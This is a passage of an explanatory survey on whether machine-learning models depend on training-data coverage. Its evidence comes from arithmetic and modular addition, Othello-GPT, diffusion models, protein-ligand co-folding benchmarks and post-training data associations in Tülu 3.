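The third row requires a comparison, because removing any data may weaken a model. Feldman and Zhang's result on CIFAR-100 is consistent with reliance on neighbours, since accuracy fell sharply on the associated test images and barely changed elsewhere. A small drop is harder to interpret. For example, CLIP lost little accuracy on sketches when researchers removed the nearest images, but many other drawings remained in the training data.

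An example for the fourth row is 47 + 38 = 85. A model that fails to carry the 1 will answer 75, while one that copies the answer to 47 + 39 will answer 86.

### Difficulty, format and tokenization

Harder inputs are often rarer. In a random sum, about one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so longer sums give a model more chances to get a borderline carry wrong. Long sums are also rarer in text, so a model that makes such errors would seem to rely on nearby examples even if it applied the same procedure at every length.

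A model can fail on rare inputs even when its method didn't come from training examples. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a method of addition directly into the weights of small language models. All ten versions got every test sum right, up to 30 digits. But every version could fail when a sum had 5 to 8 columns in a row that each added up to 9, with the exact number depending on the version. Only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains even five such columns in a row, so a test with 100 sums of each length would usually miss the problem.

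Some rare inputs are easy, so doing well on them can make a model look more general than it is. Dalton found that Olmo 3 did best on sums where a carry ran through every column, although random sums seldom have this pattern. A test of rare inputs that used only such sums would have overstated the model's ability.

Format can also mislead in both directions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-2 small on sums of numbers with up to six digits, in two formats:

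| Format | Up to 6 digits | 7 or 8 digits | 9 or 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Column by column | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |

The model could hardly add in the plain format, but in the column format it seemed to have learned addition until the numbers got longer.

Tokenization affects what counts as a new input. If a model reads numbers in groups of three digits, there are only a million possible pairs of groups. A random sum of two 60-digit numbers will be new as a whole, but the model may have seen each of its 20 pairs before. It could then add long numbers partly from memory, even though a search of the training data for the whole sum would find nothing. Tokenization can also cause errors unrelated to coverage. Bie and colleagues found that when GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places, the size of a token.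 For models that read one digit at a time, it was most often one place.

### A complete procedure for modular addition

Because behaviour is easy to misread, researchers have also looked for procedures inside models. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the other pairs right.

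They then worked out the computation from the network's weights. For each of five frequencies $k$, the network turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into angles, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each frequency contributes. Every cosine is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would have a cosine of 0.998, but no wrong answer has a cosine that high at more than one of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. This is good evidence that the network learned a procedure, since the same calculation handles pairs both in and outside the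 training set.

The network first memorized the training pairs, over 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the procedure while its loss on the test pairs stayed high, and it lost the memorized answers only after that. For much of training, it therefore contained both, and a test of its answers alone would have missed the procedure. The delay disappeared when there was enough training data. In this case, the amount of data affected how soon the procedure replaced memorization, but not which inputs the procedure worked for.

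Later researchers found that models trained on the same task with different settings learn different circuits, which they named the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that both are versions of one abstract algorithm.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less tidily. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models as they completed problems such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. One was GPT-J, which had multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. In Llama 3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers accounted for most of the performance, and 91% of these responded to simple patterns. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores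 of numbers in that range.

Together, such rules can pick out an exact answer. If other neurons favour results that end in 8 or leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems.

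This is neither a lookup table nor a learned procedure as defined here. A rule about results between 150 and 180 also helps with subtractions the model has never seen, but accuracy can vary with how well the rules work for each problem. The modular addition network also combines several partial signals, but each one works for every pair. In Llama 3, some neurons failed to respond to problems that matched their pattern. The model had plenty of applicable rules for the problems it got wrong, but together they supported the right answer slightly less strongly than on the problems it got right.

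The finding applies to models that read several digits as one token and answer without written steps. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that many of the same neurons handle symbols, word problems and code in three Llama 3 models. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. A failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a method. But the neurons were in late layers, where the answer is already readable, so the copying may have transferred the answer itself.

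Other researchers have found more orderly mechanisms that process numbers digit by digit. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

### Where newer models' errors fall

The errors that Bie and colleagues found in models from 2025 look more like faulty steps than copied answers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were in borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers.

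But a rough estimate could also produce the carry errors. The models write the leftmost digit first, so they have to judge whether a carry will come from the right. A rough estimate of the next column's total would most often get this wrong when that total is 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies instead of reliably implementing addition.

Newer models with room to reason do far better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten other models on sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of the 220 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and missed only sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol still got 19 of 20 right at 1,000 digits, so its results show little sign of dependence on coverage.

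Still, getting any number of sums right doesn't prove that a model has a procedure for all sums. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar point about people. A person's past answers always fit both addition and some other rule that differs from it only on new cases. Mohsenvand proves a version for models that can read their own earlier steps, as reasoning models do. For any finite set of tests, there is a possible model that passes them all and fails on a longer problem. His system avoids this by letting a small model see only three cells of a worksheet at a time. Only 2,446 views are possible, and the model gets all of them right, so its steps are correct at any length, provided that the ordinary program controlling the worksheet works as intended.

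### Othello without a quarter of the games

In two well-known experiments, leaving out a large amount of training data made little difference. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model saw only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

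Li and colleagues then trained the model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. The model therefore didn't need to have seen a sequence of moves to continue it legally.

The removal reduced coverage of positions less than coverage of move sequences because, as Li and colleagues note, different sequences can lead to the same position. The four openings are also rotations or reflections of one another, so every missing game had possible equivalents in the training data. To use them, the model would have had to learn this symmetry, because its input represented the squares only as arbitrary symbols.

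Other evidence suggests that the model keeps track of the board. A small classifier could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model. Changing a square in this internal board changed which moves the model predicted. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven other language models also learned the board layout. But Nikankin and colleagues cite an analysis in which an Othello model finds legal moves with many heuristics. So removing a quarter of the games may have little effect even on a model that has no single uniform procedure.

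### Two image generators with no training images in common

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and repeatedly removing some of it. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) trained pairs of these models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then started both models in each pair from the same noise.

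The models reproduced their own training images when each was trained on up to 100 photographs. With 100,000 each, they generated faces that were nearly identical across models and didn't closely resemble any training image. The same type of network thus worked like a lookup table when it had little data, but with enough data its output depended very little on which images it was trained on.

Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the outputs of models trained on two independent samples of the same kind of data. Then

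$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_1 - f_2\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_1 - \bar f\,\|^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output over all such samples. If the two models nearly always agree, the choice of sample hardly matters. But they could agree and both be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks favour certain wave-like patterns that follow the edges in an image, and keep some of these patterns even in artificial images where they don't belong. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this explanation for convolutional networks, the type used here, but not for transformers.

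The experiment replaced every training image without removing any kind of face, because both sets came from the same collection. It shows that the models didn't need particular photographs, but not that they could generate kinds of face missing from both sets.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many $n$, some arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

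The model can't have retrieved this answer, because nobody had found it. Most experts believed the opposite, so the existing literature would have pointed toward the wrong answer. But the methods were well documented. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the main ideas to earlier work on number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Erdős's own construction corresponds to one simple number field, and the new step was to use a sequence of increasingly complex ones. OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central idea without internet access.

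By exact matching, the training data did not cover the answer at all, though it probably covered the methods well. Timothy Gowers, a contributor to Alon and colleagues' paper, suggests measuring the distance between the methods and the answer by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and filling in the rest takes time $t$, the difficulty is about $2^k + t$, because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. He guesses that this proof needs few hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He also expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to explain this way.

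A single proof cannot show how a model's accuracy varies with coverage, and outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's model with the papers on number fields removed from its training data. The experiments on small models don't establish a limit for such systems either. The k-coverage limit, for instance, applies to random lookup tables, which by design have no general rules to discover. The small models also had to answer immediately or in a few fixed steps, whereas OpenAI's model could try many constructions and abandon those that failed.

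## Predicting failures on rare inputs from training coverage

If a model's accuracy depends on training coverage, developers might use coverage to predict where the model will fail. These predictions can work for groups of inputs, but they are much worse at identifying individual wrong answers, and they miss failures caused by plentiful but one-sided data.

### Rare failures behind a high average

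In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 2% are rare. It errs on 5% of the common inputs and 40% of the rare ones.

| | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 490 |
| Rare | 200 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 570 |

A developer can't tell from the overall accuracy of 94.3% that the model fails on two in five rare inputs. Rare inputs make up 2% of the total and produce 14% of the errors. Eliminating these errors would raise accuracy only to 95.1%, so a developer who watches the average has little reason to look for them.

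Testing rare inputs separately would reveal the problem, but ruling out lower error rates takes many trials. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 independent trials is $(1-p)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%, so 200 trials without an error rule out only higher rates than that, at 95% confidence. A random sample would need about 10,000 inputs to include 200 rare ones. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20, and a perfect score on those would rule out only error rates above about 14%.

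### Making and judging a forecast

One can forecast failures by choosing a measure of training coverage, fitting its relation to errors on inputs with known answers, then testing the fit on new inputs and comparing it with the model's own confidence. Accuracy often varies with coverage. It rose with nearest-neighbour similarity for CLIP, with document counts for facts, and with k in the lookup tasks.

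A forecast can predict the error rate of a group of inputs, which is useful even if nobody can tell which answers will be wrong. Suppose the model in the example is used where 30% of the inputs are rare. If its error rates stay at 5% on common inputs and 40% on rare ones, its overall error rate will rise from 5.7% to 15.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%).

Flagging individual wrong answers is harder. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the example, 14.0% of the wrong answers and 1.3% of the right ones are on rare inputs. If the only score is whether an input is common or rare, then

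$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.140 - 0.013}{2} \approx 0.56$$

Predicting failures from training coverage is barely better than guessing because most errors are on common inputs, even though rare inputs have eight times the error rate of common ones.

Comparing coverage with confidence matters because confidence is usually easier to obtain. If a model is already less confident on rare inputs, a coverage measure may add very little to predictions of failure.

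### Counting word sequences to detect wrong answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, made this comparison for language models. They used the RedPajama-INCITE models, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They measured confidence as the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and coverage as how often n-grams (sequences of n tokens) from the question and answer appear in the corpus. They also computed an n-gram score, which is high when the corpus often continues a sequence the same way the text does.

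They then trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Half the answers in each sample were right, so guessing would score 50%. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions, while CoQA contains questions about a passage in the prompt. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The decision trees apply up to three cutoffs in a row.

| Questions | Confidence, one cutoff | Confidence, decision tree | Tree with raw counts | Tree with n-gram score |
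|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

Raw counts added only 0.8 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on CoQA. On NQ-Open, the gain was 14 points over the tree without counts but 8.5 over a single cutoff. The results varied a lot between the five random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points. The trees with counts also used the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not explain all of the improvement.

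Part of the benefit on NQ-Open seems to have little to do with rare topics. When the model was asked when the Tower of London was finished, it answered only "Q:", the label that introduces each question in the prompt. Outputs like this have a characteristic frequency in the corpus, and one tree used it to isolate a group of 57 wrong answers, which makes it a useful filter for a formatting fault. However, this tree used the n-gram score, which did not raise accuracy on NQ-Open, so it is unclear how much of the gain from raw counts also comes from filtering out such outputs.

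Counts for the question alone had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two sets of factual questions, close to the figure in the invented example. On CoQA, these counts had no measurable relation to accuracy, presumably because the passage supplies the answer whether or not the training data covered the subject.

### Words that occur once in the training text

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, built a grammar test around rare words, since standard tests mostly use common ones. They grouped the nouns and verbs in two training corpora, of 10 million and 100 million words, by how often they occur. They then had Llama 3.1-405B write sentences with these words and swapped the words between sentences. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". As in BLiMP,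 a model should assign higher probability to the correct sentences.

They tested eight small models trained on each corpus. The table shows how many percentage points average accuracy fell from words that occurred at least 512 times to the rarest group.

| Test | Example of an incorrect sentence | Drop, 10 million words | Drop, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The boat is sleeping on the mat | 31.9 | 29.1 |
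| Word form | He couldn't sleeping last night | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | The strategists analyzes | 12.6 | 7.9 |

Frequency mattered most for meaning and least for agreement, where the relation was weak with the larger corpus. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model can spot a plural from its "-s" without knowing the noun. This fits Oba and colleagues' finding that models could apply agreement to invented words with a regular plural ending.

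Even for words that occur only once, accuracy stayed clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. One explanation is that most of these models process words in pieces, so they can use familiar pieces to interpret an unfamiliar word. The researchers tested this by training a model that processes whole words. On the meaning test, its accuracy fell to chance for words that occur once in the 100-million-word corpus, but not with the smaller corpus. A single occurrence can therefore sometimes be enough to learn something about a word's meaning, although a model may process that occurrence several times if training repeats the corpus.

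The results probably overstate how well the models handle rare words in general. For the meaning test, Algayres and colleagues kept a pair of sentences only if Llama could work out how to use each word from one training sentence. They did this to keep the test fair, but it excluded words whose few occurrences reveal little about their meaning.

The experiment also shows why a forecast fitted to one model may not suit another. Models trained on 100 million words did better on the rarest words than models trained on 10 million, even when those words occurred the same number of times in both corpora. Among models trained on the larger corpus, the gap between the best and worst accuracy on meaning was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common. A word's low count therefore predicts lower accuracy, but not how much lower for a given model.

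### Protein–ligand complexes unlike the training data

Scientific models provide a test case in which rare inputs matter more than common ones. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. Chemists call the drug molecule a ligand and its position and shape in the pocket a pose. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structures of the protein and ligand together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, but drug developers often want predictions for molecules unlike any in the archive.

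Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, introduced Runs N' Poses, a test set of 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of four co-folding models. They published the final version of the study in May 2026 as *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. Their coverage measure is a form of nearest-neighbour similarity:

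$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times (\text{share of the pocket that matches}) \times (\text{overlap of the ligand poses})$$

If 80% of the pocket lines up with a training complex's pocket, and the two ligands overlap by 0.5 in shape and chemistry, the similarity is 40. A prediction succeeds if the ligand is typically within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position and the distances between ligand and protein are accurate.

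All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* describes the decline as nearly linear, down to about 20% for the most novel poses. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested a newer selection of models on 90 ligands with a similarity below 20. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand:

| Model | Success of the most confident prediction | Average success of all 25 |
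|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

With 90 ligands, each success rate in the first column is uncertain by roughly 8 or 9 percentage points either way. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on seven more ligands than Protenix.

These failures would be hard to see in an ordinary test because most test cases resemble the training data. Three quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity to the training data above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older and widely used test set. In a version of Runs N' Poses that excludes the most common kinds of ligand, only 76 of 2,073 systems are in the least similar group, according to the benchmark-hosting site Polaris.

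Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by giving the measured shape of each protein to a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a pocket using approximate physics. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not harder to dock when the protein's shape was known. But a co-folding model also has to predict that shape, which may be harder for unfamiliar complexes.

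They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex, with small adjustments. Judged only by the ligand's position, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on the more familiar complexes, so a nearest-neighbour approach could account for much of AlphaFold 3's success there. The method isn't practical, because they needed the measured answer to find the most similar complex. Biozentrum's *AI models still reach limits in drug discovery* (2026), from the group's own institute, concludes that the models memorize and interpolate between known examples instead of understanding the physics of binding. The drop in accuracy on less similar complexes supports the claim that they memorize and interpolate, but success on a quarter of the least similar ligands suggests that some of what the models learn also applies to complexes unlike those in training.

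Some of that success came from common ligands in unfamiliar pockets. When the researchers left out ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, success at low similarity fell. A forecast would therefore be more accurate if it used both the similarity of the whole complex to the training data and the number of similar ligands there.

### Newer models and more data

More training data can raise average accuracy without making a model better on unfamiliar inputs. Boltz-2, released in 2025, could learn from over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1, so more of the test complexes were similar to something in its training data. But Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement at a given level of similarity. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, points out a similar decline in two other successors, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3,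 although Pearl did better overall than earlier models.

A larger improvement came in February 2026, when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug design system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least similar complexes in Runs N' Poses. A blog post by Dubach gives success rates of 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. A forecast fitted to AlphaFold 3 would have greatly underestimated IsoDDE's success rate.

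### Confidence compared with similarity

Co-folding models also report a confidence score, the ipTM, for how well they placed the ligand relative to the protein. Škrinjar and colleagues took equal numbers of right and wrong predictions from each similarity group and used the score to separate them. Boltz-1's score classified 70% to 90% of them correctly, depending on the group, while the other models' scores classified fewer than 75% correctly. No model's score became clearly less reliable as similarity to the training data fell.

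*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) compares the ipTM with a new measure, the CORE Score, which is high when a model's repeated predictions for the same complex agree closely. These are the AUROCs within four groups of complexes:

| Similarity to the training data | ipTM | CORE Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Second lowest | 0.73 | 0.81 |
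| Second highest | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Highest | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Each row compares complexes with roughly the same similarity, so differences in coverage can explain little of these results. Confidence and agreement therefore contain information that similarity lacks. But repeated predictions can agree on a wrong answer. For one complex, the model Chai-1's predictions clustered around a pose just outside the 2-ångström limit, and the CORE Score was 0.885 although none of the predictions was correct.

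Confidence is much less useful for choosing among poses of the same ligand. In the test on 90 unfamiliar ligands, AlphaFold 3's most confident pose succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often than its average pose, and for two of the four models the most confident pose did slightly worse than average.

### Failures caused by narrow data

Models can also fail where there is plenty of data, if the data favors the wrong answer. Some ligands bind to a secondary site on a protein instead of the main one. When Walters tested Boltz-2 on such ligands, it placed most of them in the main site. The cause is uncertain, but many researchers suspect an imbalance in the data, because the archive has hundreds of structures with ligands in main sites and only a few with ligands elsewhere.

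In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied failures of this kind in language models. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If prompts in one dataset share some incidental feature, such as unusually formal wording, a model may learn to produce that dataset's behaviour whenever the feature appears. The researchers looked for examples in Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has released all of the model's post-training data.

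Their tool for tracing such failures, TURF, first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. One might be "uses formal vocabulary". TURF turns the descriptions into embeddings and sorts those of the prompts into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. Given a bad response, it then works backwards:

1. A language model describes the response and picks out the features most responsible for the failure, such as unnecessary code.
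2. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses closest to each of those features.
3. It counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among the matching training examples.
4. Of all the features of the failing prompt, it names the one whose group has the highest count as the likely trigger.

Tülu 3 once answered a language question with code because, according to TURF, the prompt was so formal. The group of descriptions for formal, elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

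Tülu 3 also answers mathematics problems less accurately when they contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python tool. Tülu 3 cannot run SymPy, so it sometimes invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

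Like other methods that search the training data, TURF finds associations. It does not adjust for how common each group of descriptions is overall, so a feature that appears throughout the data could get a high count without triggering anything. The LaTeX test shows that the notation changes the model's behaviour, but not that this dataset is the reason.

### Retraining with different data

To test cause and effect, Murray and colleagues changed the training data for two other behaviours. The first was denying true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he did not invent it. One dataset contains about 250 questions in the same format that wrongly credit someone with an invention, such as James Watt with the airplane, and trains the model to reject them.

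The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples, and the models trained on fewer of them rejected true facts less often. Adding questions in the same format about real inventors, with correct answers, also reduced these rejections. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the dataset, which contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, also made rejections of true facts less common, so other kinds of examples had contributed too.

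The second behaviour was harmless. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and the phrase follows 93% of such problems. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When the researchers varied the proportion of training examples that contained it, its frequency in the models' answers also changed.

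These experiments retrained only the supervised stage of post-training. In the released models, later reinforcement learning strengthened some learned associations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Murray and colleagues also found such associations in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

A simple count of training examples would not have predicted the failure on Franklin. Text about him and his lightning rod is common, and the post-training data included hundreds of questions in the right format, but too few examples combined this format with a true fact. To predict the failure from coverage, a developer would have had to know in advance that this combination mattered.

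### Closed corpora, paraphrases and rare successes

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count or search it. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They could map where this failure occurs but could not trace it to the training data.

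One substitute is the probability that a model assigns to the input, since models tend to do better on more probable text. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used this probability to predict errors on idioms, metaphors and similar expressions before the model had answered. A simple average of it over the sentence caught no errors for several of the larger models on the hardest tests. More detailed features, such as the least expected word and the model's uncertainty at each position, improved detection on every dataset. But the method measures how surprising the wording is, so it can miss errors on common expressions that have an unusual meaning in context.

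Even with an open corpus, exact matching misses paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open questions never occur in the RedPajama corpus, including some made of ordinary words. Many questions therefore look new even when the corpus covers their subject well. Comparing protein sequences can also miss close matches. Researchers often treat a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many proteins below that threshold that share their overall shape, pocket and way of binding a ligand with a training example.

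A model can be right on rare inputs, so assuming it will fail on all of them is also a mistake. If the model in the invented example refused all rare inputs, it would avoid 80 wrong answers but lose 120 right ones. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three co-folding models on ligands that bind to part of a coronavirus protein, using structures measured after the training cutoffs. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position. Another version of the study, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reports that the models can be accurate even for ligands unlike those in their training data. The study covers only one protein, so the models may succeed less often on others.

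Information supplied with the input may also make up for poor training coverage. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Boltz-2 on 50 novel targets and 50 that resembled its training data, with and without an alignment, a list of related protein sequences that co-folding models normally use. Without alignments, Boltz-2 succeeded on 2% of the novel targets and 66% of the familiar ones. With them, its success rate rose to 46% on the novel targets and stayed at 66% on the familiar ones. A coverage measure based only on similar training structures would give a target the same score with or without an alignment.
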